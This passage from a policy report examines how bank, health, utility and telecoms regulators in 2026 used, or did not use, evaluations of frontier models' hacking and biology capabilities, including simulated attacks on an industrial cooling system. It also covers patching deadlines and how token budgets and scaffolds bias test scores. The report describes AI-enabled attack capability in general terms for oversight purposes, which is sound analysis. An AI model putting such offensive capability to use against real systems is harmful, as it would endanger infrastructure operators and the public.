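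The two authorities presented the expectations at an industry roundtable they hosted with the prime minister's department and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. They asked firms to concentrate on "getting the basics right" and wanted boards to know where their business uses AI and who is accountable for the risks. The expectations therefore covered both attacks from outside and failures of firms' own AI systems. Having a single set is convenient for boards, but an evaluation of a model's hacking skills is much more relevant to the attacks than to the failures.

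New Zealand could have used several rounds of AISI results, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3, but it still asked mainly for basic controls. This suggests that the extra evidence did not change the advice much. Basic controls help against most attackers, however capable their models are, so a regulator does not need precise scores to recommend them.

### Canada, Singapore and South Africa

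Crisanto and colleagues also surveyed authorities in Canada, Singapore and South Africa. They give only the year, 2026, for these responses, all of which came before the survey was published in September.

| Jurisdiction and date | Instrument | Legal force | Evaluation cited, according to Crisanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2026 | Two technology risk bulletins from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, one on generative and agentic AI and one on frontier AI | Considerations for firms, no new rule | None mentioned |
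| Singapore, 2026 | Taskforce of the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the banks' association | None in itself, but it will develop guidance | None mentioned |
| South Africa, 2026 | Communication to the industry from the South African Reserve Bank | Expectations for firms, no new rule mentioned | None mentioned |

The Canadian authority wanted boards and senior managers to receive timely information on how faster attacks could affect their firm's defences and recovery. The South African Reserve Bank set out expectations on continuous monitoring and the role of boards. Singapore's taskforce began with information-sharing, so its banks will have a say in the guidance before they have to follow it. This should make the guidance more practical, but the banks could use their influence to make it less demanding.

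### Did authorities write new rules?

Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities were strengthening existing frameworks on cyber risk and operational resilience instead of creating new regimes for AI. The finding also fits New Zealand, where the two authorities acted a month after the survey came out and built their expectations on existing obligations. Hong Kong asked banks to review the controls they already had, and the Australian letters drew on existing duties. None of the measures described here is a new binding rule on AI-enabled attacks.

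The finding fits US federal regulators less well. The survey's entry for the United States is a speech and congressional testimony by Bowman, neither of which changed what banks had to do. Over the same period, regulators narrowed their guidance on model risk and made it harder to issue formal criticism. The authorities agreed that they did not need new rules but disagreed about how hard to press banks under existing ones.

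Some supervisors also created new tools without changing the rules. Besides Hong Kong's testing framework, Germany's BaFin set up a division for targeted IT inspections that take far less time than full reviews. These inspections could affect banks more than another letter would, because inspectors can check whether a bank has sped up its patching.

Timing may explain part of the result. The survey appeared five months after the Mythos announcement, and a new financial rule often takes longer than that to draft, consult on and adopt. Some people who spoke to Anand and colleagues in October expected more formal guidance in some jurisdictions. The survey also covers only eleven jurisdictions, several of which already had detailed rules on cyber risk. A country without such rules might need to write new ones.

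Relying on existing rules also affects how much evidence regulators publish. An authority that proposes a new rule usually has to explain its reasons and answer objections, so a bank could ask which tests the authority relied on and under what conditions they were run. A letter based on an existing duty doesn't have to go through that process. APRA could therefore warn its industry within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and other authorities could set expectations without naming any tests.

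## How do health regulators use evaluations of frontier models?

Software for diagnosing or treating patients must satisfy medical-device rules before it reaches a clinic. Bank supervisors generally impose no such requirement before banks use the AI tools they buy. Health regulators therefore examine AI products more closely, but they focus on the finished product and its medical purpose rather than the frontier model inside it.

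There is no documented case of a health regulator relying on an AISI or CAISI evaluation, or on a developer's system card, to approve a clinical tool or set a cyber security duty for hospitals. There is also no documented link between these evaluations or system cards and the rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The closest thing to a link is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) suggestion in August 2026 that model developers could give it such documents in confidence.

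### Approval for a stated purpose

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. What the maker must prove depends on that intended use and on how much harm an error could cause. Most AI devices get to market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

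The FDA's December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a diabetes app, shows how small a part the underlying model can play. Patients with type 2 diabetes talk or type to the app, which gives them insulin instructions under a plan their doctor has set. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the company bills UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The language model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the doses.

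FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares UpDoc with an older insulin-dosing product, the d-Nav System, and finds that both have the same intended use and kinds of user. The supporting evidence consists of usability studies with patients and clinicians, plus documents on the software's design, testing, risks and cyber security. The FDA wrote "not applicable" under clinical studies. The summary includes no benchmark score and does not use the words "language model". UpDoc may later add languages or new insulin products under a plan the FDA has already authorised, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

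This is a sensible way to check a dose calculator, but the conversation can still cause harm. If the language model recorded a blood glucose reading of 58 as 158, the algorithm would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. Only a test of the app could reveal how often that happens, since a model's score on medical exam questions would not.

The sparse summary may also explain why there are conflicting accounts of the market. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content). UpDoc only announced its clearance in late June 2026, and the FDA's summary did not reveal that the app used a language model.

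The UK also starts from intended purpose, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not usually approve devices itself. Makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, declare that their products meet the rules and register them, while independent "approved bodies" assess riskier devices. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK government, found that many AI products enter the market as Class I devices, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits.

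### What a reviewer could take from Microsoft's study

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

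The differences are large, and the test is closer to clinical work than a multiple-choice exam is, because both sides had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A device reviewer could take the results as good evidence that the system can gather information and reach a diagnosis in a simulation. The results would also help in designing a clinical study, for example in choosing how large an improvement to look for.

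The reviewer would still need to know the product's intended use, and "diagnoses hard cases" is too vague. If the intended use were "suggests further tests to emergency physicians treating adults with chest pain," the maker would need results for those patients and users. Microsoft compared the system with physicians, but a hospital would more likely have physicians use it. Physicians using the system could be less accurate than the system alone if they dismissed its correct suggestions, or more accurate if they caught its mistakes.

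The choice of physicians matters too. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, pointed out that Microsoft left specialists out of the comparison, even though specialists or multidisciplinary teams normally handle cases as complex as the *New England Journal* ones. The 47-point gap on those cases is therefore little evidence of how the AI would compare with a hospital that would have called in a specialist.

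Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In 1,000 emergency cases, a system that is right 80% of the time makes 200 wrong diagnoses, while physicians who are right 47% of the time make 530. The system could still be less safe if its 200 mistakes include many more missed heart attacks, so a reviewer would want the errors broken down by severity and type of patient. The emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of records from one Boston hospital, so the maker would also have to show that the system works elsewhere.

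Microsoft's MAI-DxO can run on models from several developers, and IT Home reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. Much of the improvement came from the underlying models, and Microsoft's coordinating software added to it. A device application would have to specify one configuration, and a score achieved with GPT-5.5 would not automatically apply to a version running on a cheaper model.

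EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the study did not establish whether patients do better. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital. The hospital study could provide much of the missing evidence if it uses the configuration Microsoft wants to sell and follows patients long enough to see which diagnoses were right.

### The FDA's proposal for generative tools

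Reviewers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its possible inputs, which is impractical when a patient can say anything to the system. On 18 August 2026 the FDA therefore asked for comments on a different approach, loosely based on how doctors are examined and licensed.

The maker would first run a large set of tests on the device, checking, for example, whether it recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose, admits uncertainty and works equally well for different groups of patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten such elements. The maker would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, perhaps by running the device on past patients' data or alongside clinicians who cannot see its answers. The FDA might want a prospective clinical study for some devices, but not all.

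The FDA would want more evidence the more the software directs or takes action and the more serious a wrong answer could be, much as the OCC suggests for banks' own AI. Advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone would rank low, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high even if the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily lower the ranking.

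The FDA said it would evaluate the final device as configured for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Foundation models are general-purpose models that other companies build products on, including the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The FDA also warned that a model may have been trained on a public benchmark's questions, that the benchmark may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, or that its cases may not resemble real patients.

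A system card could still reach a reviewer through what the FDA calls a Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would voluntarily send the FDA confidential information, such as the model's known failures, its results on health benchmarks for different groups of patients, and a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the file would not clear the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

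The file could be most useful after approval. When a developer updates a model that dozens of medical products depend on, the makers of those products may not know what changed. If the developer had committed to give notice, each maker could repeat its tests before switching. But developers have little incentive to disclose their models' weaknesses, and the FDA asked in the paper what would make a voluntary file worthwhile.

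None of this is binding yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and the agency did not intend it to set expectations for evidence in future applications. Comments closed on 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years after a 2021 action plan. In the meantime, the agency made policy by precedent, one device at a time, and it may do so again.

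The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this because a study before launch covers only one version of a model. The argument is good for software that changes often, but weaker for errors that could kill someone before the monitoring detects a pattern.

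### Chatbots and AI scribes

A general chatbot that answers health questions may fall outside medical device regulation. The UK regulator, the MHRA, said in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose model was unlikely to qualify as a device if its developer made no medical claims for it. A model would probably qualify if a company adapted it for medical purposes or claimed it could be used for them.

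In January 2026, OpenAI tested the boundary of what counts as a medical device with ChatGPT Health, which uses people's own health records to explain test results and help them prepare for appointments. OpenAI says it is not a diagnostic tool, but *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that a company's statement of intended use does not settle that question for the FDA. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the product back from the UK and the EU while it worked through extra compliance measures.

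US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. The FDA updated its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

Under these rules, a developer that advertises its chatbot's high diagnostic score may be making a medical claim, which could help make the chatbot a regulated device. But the score would not be enough to get the device approved.

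The MHRA also set out in 2026 when "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and write it up, count as medical devices. According to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, a tool is a device if it supports diagnosis or treatment, or places orders without a clinician's review, but not if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests billing-style codes for a clinician to check. Both kinds of tool can run on the same language model.

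The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them, even if doctors use them in the same way. A summary that leaves out a symptom can affect a diagnosis however the product is marketed. The MHRA ran into a related problem in the AI Airlock, a sandbox where it tries out its rules with developers. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. A regulator that classifies products by their intended purpose therefore needs a way to test whether they stay within that purpose.

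The UK rules may change. In September 2026 the National Commission recommended clearer definitions of a device, staged authorisation with evidence from early use, more regular performance reporting, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. The recommendations are advisory, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) left the government's response for a later document.

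### Cyber attacks on hospitals and devices

Hospitals heard about Claude Mythos Preview largely from their own industry. On 18 May, Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, published a white paper on the model with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the white paper's findings. The first two repeat Anthropic's account of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

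Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* also includes a projection that Chinese firms would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, somewhat longer than the lag AISI later estimated for earlier open models.

The American Hospital Association reported that, after the Five Eyes agencies' June statement, its cyber adviser, John Riggi, told hospitals to protect life-critical services first and to prepare for long periods of care without their usual systems. He also repeated the agencies' timescale of "months, not years".

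There is no documented link between an evaluation of a frontier model and any cybersecurity demand by the US health department, NHS England, the FDA or the MHRA. They may have circulated advice privately. They also had less need for a new demand, because existing duties already cover attacks of this kind.

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to assess the risks to electronic patient data and reduce them to a reasonable level. As in finance, such a general standard can require more as the threat grows. The health department proposed a more specific version in January 2025, including a 15-day limit for patching critical flaws. Mythos did not exist then, so the proposal was not based on the 2026 evaluations.

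Since 2023, US law has separately required makers of internet-capable devices to include in their applications a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale and a list of each device's software components. If an AI model finds a flaw in a widely used component, the maker can use the list to work out quickly which of its devices contain that component. In England, NHS trusts have duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 and assess their own data security every year.

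Faster patching is harder in a hospital than in a bank. A scanner or infusion pump may stay in use for a decade or more, the hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to supply or approve a patch, and someone has to take the machine out of use to install it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and a capability score would not have given those trusts any information they needed.

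Some hospitals have therefore put recovery first. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Corewell Health, a Michigan hospital group, assumes that Mythos-level capabilities will become widely available and plans to withstand and recover from fast automated attacks, "not just prevent them". An evaluation could still help hospitals set priorities, but AISI's corporate and industrial cyber ranges do not show how far a model would get in a network of medical devices.

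### Biology and orders for DNA

Developers also test whether a model could help someone use biology to cause harm. They measure its knowledge, its advice on laboratory problems, and its "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. System cards usually report the conclusions and leave out details that could be misused, so a regulator cannot check the tasks as it might check those in a cyber benchmark.

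Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that people who used the model to write a plan for a biological-weapons scenario scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out a serious risk and released the model with stronger safeguards. The participants only wrote plans, so the trial did not measure whether anyone could have carried them out. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

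Both decisions had consequences, but the companies made them under their own policies. Government rules for synthetic DNA arose differently. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is.

In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI led to a screening framework in April 2024, which made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding. Concern about AI therefore shaped the framework, but the framework came out a year before the Opus 4 result and was not based on any published score for a particular model. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. His order dealt with the safety of biological research and cited no evaluation of an AI model. The UK's screening guidance,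 from October 2024, is voluntary.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions and, separately, for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for biological risks. It did not make the screening rules depend on CAISI's findings.

There is a practical reason to keep order screening separate from model evaluations: a supplier has to decide whether to fill an order, and a dangerous sequence is dangerous whether or not the customer used a chatbot. Evaluations could matter more in deciding how much to spend on screening. If models make it easier for novices to plan an attack, it becomes more important to stop them when they try to obtain physical materials.

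Tests of the screening software have had a more direct effect. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some screening programs missed. They had warned suppliers and software makers beforehand, and several updated their programs. The design tools are specialised, unlike frontier models such as Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, but the researchers tested the screening software itself, so its makers knew what to fix without waiting for a new rule.

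## How do energy, water and telecoms regulators use evaluations of frontier models?

"Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on a power plant's cooling system, is the published test most relevant to utilities. In May 2026, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven steps of the attack in three of ten attempts. The result shows that a frontier model can sometimes get from ordinary office computers to industrial controls and interfere with them. Whether it could do so at a real plant depends on how closely that plant resembles the simulation.

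One difference between plants is how their controls can be reached. Some plants send data out through a device that physically blocks incoming traffic, while others let a supplier log in remotely to service a pump. The evaluation result is much more relevant to a plant with remote access.

Industrial controllers also come from many manufacturers, and some have been running for decades, so a model might have to find new flaws at each plant. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra source code in its trials, but an attacker usually won't have the source code of a turbine controller.

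Even an attacker who reaches the controls may not damage the plant, because many plants have separate protective systems that stop equipment when it overheats, and staff can often take manual control. The attack might then cause an outage but leave the machinery intact. A failed attempt could also alert staff, which could not happen on AISI's undefended ranges.

A small waterworks with remotely controlled pumps and no security team may therefore resemble the simulation more than a nuclear plant does. But an attacker does not always need to reach the controls to disrupt operations. In 2021 criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, which shut down its pipeline for several days as a precaution. So Mythos Preview's failure in April, when it got stuck in the office IT section of "Cooling Tower", offered operators only limited reassurance.

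There is no documented case of the US cyber security agency or US grid regulators basing a demand on "Cooling Tower" or any other named evaluation. In 2026 they responded mostly to other aspects of AI.

### CISA's three-day deadline

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give orders to civilian federal agencies but mostly advises the companies that run US infrastructure. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones.

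The deadline for the most urgent flaws is three days. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, these include flaws that attackers can exploit automatically and that CISA has listed as already exploited. The agency must also check whether anyone has used the flaw against the affected system.

A power company does not have to follow the directive, but CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to do so, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. The three-day deadline could still influence what a state regulator or an insurer considers good practice.

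CISA's stated reasons were that AI was increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. WaterISAC, an industry body through which US water utilities share information about threats, made the connection to particular models. In a note added to its summary of the directive, *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*, an analyst cited the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a reason to expect attackers to exploit newly published flaws even sooner.

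The three-day deadline depends partly on evidence of real attacks, so CISA does not need to estimate how a test score would carry over to a defended network. But the first victims may have no warning. If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw within hours of its publication, they can attack before CISA adds the flaw to the list.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also expected some attacks to succeed. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) described a shift in US strategy over recent years from preventing attacks to withstanding them.

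### The June executive order and Gold Eagle

CISA issued the directive eight days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would speed up the defence of federal systems. It also required CISA to help infrastructure operators, including "local utilities", get access to cyber security tools.

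Those tools could include what the order calls "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not authorise requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

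This is a formal role for a capability evaluation, but it affects the help utilities may get rather than their obligations. A small electricity company could receive a powerful model because of the model's score on a secret test. The company would not know the test's token budget or whether the target had defenders, so it would still have to find out how well the model works on its own systems.

The order also created the Gold Eagle clearing house. The White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War running it alongside industry partners. S&P Global reports that the clearing house uses frontier models such as Mythos.

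Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates, checks the reports and decides which flaws are most urgent. It then sends selected reports to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University where researchers and software makers coordinate fixes. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the coordination stage has a long track record, so the sorting is the new part. The main benefit for a utility should be a shorter list of flaws to fix, with advice on which to fix first.

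A utility does not have to join Gold Eagle, submit reports to it or install anything. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also from Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle does not replace existing ways of reporting flaws or attacks. If a water company discovers an intruder in its network, it must still report the intrusion through the usual channels.

A company that reports a flaw may worry its regulator will use the information against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection against lawsuits, public disclosure and regulatory action, but it lapsed in 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. K&L Gates also warned that companies should not assume the law covers reports that pass through a university's platform.

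By late July the government had not published instructions for companies on joining. K&L Gates thought energy, telecoms and other operators might get better tools "alongside new expectations" on reporting and fixing flaws. If many utilities receive the same ranked list, a regulator could reasonably ask a utility why it ignored the first item. A voluntary service could then affect what counts as reasonable care, much as the UK's joint statement may for banks.

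### What grid regulators did about AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. In 2026 both acted quickly on AI, but their main concern was how much electricity data centres use.

A large data centre can switch to backup power within moments if it detects a disturbance on the grid. If several do so at once, the sudden drop in demand can make the disturbance worse. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May about such "computational loads", lists seven "Essential Actions". Companies did have to acknowledge the alert and answer questions, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains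 that they face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions.

In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC then ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a proposal in November. These measures did not need a capability evaluation, because a model's skill at hacking does not affect how much power its data centre draws.

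NERC does not appear to have issued a similar public alert about frontier models' cyber abilities. It may have warned companies privately, since its information-sharing centre sends restricted notices to its members.

The two risks can overlap, because an intruder who switched off a large data centre could also disturb the grid. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, by the US think tank IFP, makes this connection and cites Mythos Preview in arguing that NERC has moved too slowly. IFP is campaigning for a policy, but the overlap gives grid regulators a practical reason to look at cyber evaluations when they set rules for data centres.

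NERC's mandatory cyber rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, take much longer to change. In July 2024 NERC asked FERC to approve changes that would let companies make more use of virtual machines (simulated computers that share hardware). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives April 2028 as the date the changes take effect, more than three and a half years after the request. At that pace, a CIP standard based on a particular test score would probably be out of date before companies had to follow it.

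FERC's audits found problems that an attacker could exploit without a frontier model. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary of a 13 October staff report by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes new power plants that were selling electricity before their owners had registered them. One company operated above the registration threshold for more than a year.

Auditors also found outside firms controlling several companies' plants from one place. Each company had rated its own systems as low impact, although together the systems were important enough for stricter rules. An attacker who broke into the shared control point might reach all the plants. A simulation of one plant does not measure that risk.

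The staff report covers AI, which FERC calls "super intelligence", only as a tool inside companies' networks. Auditors found that companies generally controlled these tools but varied in how they handled the tools' access to important systems and information. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* describes a New York State order that likewise asked about utilities' own use of AI.

| Measure | Legal force | Deadline | Subject | Source |
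|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC alert, 4 May 2026 | Companies must reply but need not carry out the actions | Acknowledge by 11 May, answer 33 questions in August | Data centres' effect on the grid | Morgan Lewis |
| CISA directive, 10 June 2026 | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for utilities | Three days for the most urgent flaws | Faster discovery and exploitation of flaws | Inside Privacy |
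| FERC order, 16 July 2026 | Binding on NERC | Propose standards by 31 December | Data centres' effect on the grid | FERC |
| New York order, 2026 | Binding on 12 electric, gas and water utilities | Report by 16 November | Utilities' own use of AI | Ampyx Cyber |
| CIP changes, approved 2026 | Mandatory standards | Take effect on 1 April 2028 | Virtual machines | Troutman Energy Report |

### Water, nuclear and telecoms in the United States

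Some infrastructure operators heard about Mythos from state officials. California's Office of Emergency Services circulated a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, for information only, drawing on Anthropic's account. The bulletin attributes some points to Anthropic but states as fact that the model shows a "major jump in cyber capability" and can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

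WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* took a calmer approach. It passed on a list of 13 risks compiled by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and others. They described each as a faster version of an existing risk. A small water company can use such a list without interpreting a test result.

Federal law already requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, every five years. The largest systems had to certify their latest review by March 2025, more than a year before the Mythos announcement, and some may not have to certify another until 2030. The smallest covered systems had until 30 June 2026, so they could still take the new models into account.

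Nuclear plants have a stricter duty. Since 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required them to protect important digital systems against a defined level of attack, known as the design basis threat. The NRC could update that definition if it concluded from a capability evaluation that attackers had become more capable, and plants might then need stronger protection.

In telecoms, by contrast, the Federal Communications Commission withdrew a ruling in November 2025 that had required phone and internet companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It had adopted the ruling that January. As a result, US carriers had fewer explicit federal duties when Anthropic announced Mythos than a year earlier.

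### Existing duties in the UK and the EU

UK infrastructure regulators enforce general standards, much as the FCA does. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, including NHS trusts, to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risks. The energy regulator Ofgem and the government's energy department jointly enforce the regulations for electricity and gas in Great Britain, with fines of up to £17 million.

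Telecoms companies have separate duties under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. They must install each patch within a period that suits the severity of the risk. Ofcom could therefore expect faster patching if there is evidence that vulnerabilities can be exploited faster, as bank supervisors can under DORA.

The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, five months before the Mythos announcement, so its original proposals did not rest on the 2026 evaluations. Those proposals extended the rules to data centres and to larger companies that manage other organisations' IT, and required companies to give a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours.

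The main EU law is the NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers energy, drinking water, waste water and telecoms, among other sectors. Operators must manage their cyber risks in a way that reflects the state of the art, the cost and their exposure. They must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. NIS2 does not set a patching deadline for power or water companies, which leaves much to national law and the authorities that enforce it. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, supports those authorities but cannot order a utility to act.

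The European Commission's July 2026 Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI is a policy document and cannot by itself create duties for operators. Any binding duties would have to come through NIS2, national law or new legislation.

### Why patching takes longer in physical plant

Utilities face the same obstacles to patching as hospitals, but taking one device out of service can stop a whole plant. A controller that runs a boiler or chemical dosing system may have no spare, and a faulty patch could make the equipment operate dangerously.

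POWER Magazine, a trade publication, reports that patches for power-sector software have historically required months of coordination with suppliers. It also notes that models such as Mythos Preview can write usable patches, which could shorten that process. But the power company still has to test the patch on its own equipment and find a safe time to install it.

Suppose a generating unit must stop for a day to install each patch. Ten urgent patches a year would halt its production for ten days, or about 2.7% of the year. If the company waited for an annual shutdown instead, a flaw discovered at a random time would stay unpatched for six months on average. A three-day deadline could therefore itself cause outages, while waiting for routine maintenance could give attackers months to exploit the flaw.

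A fairer rule would set one deadline for making the flaw hard to reach and a later one for patching it. The company could quickly close a supplier's remote connection, separate the controls from the office network or watch the affected machine more closely. It would then install the patch at the next safe opportunity.

Several US authorities already allow something like this. NERC's standard for the more important grid systems gives companies 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in other ways. The Transportation Security Administration's directives for major pipelines, issued after the Colonial attack, let operators use other protections when a patch would severely disrupt operations, provided they describe those protections and give a timeline. CISA's June directive makes patching the default but tells federal agencies to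 contact CISA if a patch would be very difficult to install.

The NERC and pipeline provisions predate the 2026 evaluations, so they reflect experience with industrial equipment rather than a judgement about frontier models. The new evidence makes the interim protections more important, because 70-day and 30-day patching processes both look slow if a model can write an exploit in a few hours. Closing the remote connection on the first day could help more than shortening the deadline by 40 days.

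Utilities also need enough staff to fix flaws. Denaburg, of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, lists staffing and patching processes among the main challenges. A critic quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* argued that "coordination does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes require. Gold Eagle could add to utilities' backlog if it finds flaws faster than they can fix them.

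In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy contrasted the 15 minutes AI can take to exploit a flaw with the months a utility may need to recover. The company supplies equipment to utilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the two figures measure different things. But recovery deserves its own target. A regulator could ask a water company how long it can run its pumps by hand, or a grid operator how quickly it can rebuild a control system from clean copies.

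Interim protections can also become permanent, or lapse before the patch is installed. A supplier may need its remote connection back after a week, or staff may forget why they blocked it and reopen it. A regulator that lets a plant postpone a patch should therefore check that the protections still work and that the plant installs the patch at the next shutdown.

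## Which caveats survive the move from evaluation to regulation?

In its April post on Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute stated how many tokens and attempts it had allowed, and said that it had given the model access to an undefended network. Claudia Buch's July letter to euro-area banks mentions none of these conditions, and other financial authorities passed on only some of them. Omitting them does not necessarily exaggerate the threat, because some made the model look weaker than it may be.

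### Biases in opposite directions

A token cap makes a model look weaker. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats ability as a curve that rises with computing power, so a score is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. When AISI raised the budget for its self-contained cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' estimated time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed "The Last Ones", which involves taking over a network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 20 million would have reported that no model could do it.

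The size of this bias depends on the task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit and seeing the result. Omitting the token budget therefore matters more in a document about hacking than in one about medical advice.

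A simple scaffold has a similar effect to a token cap. AISI acknowledged in May that its basic scaffold lowered success rates in its time-horizon tests.

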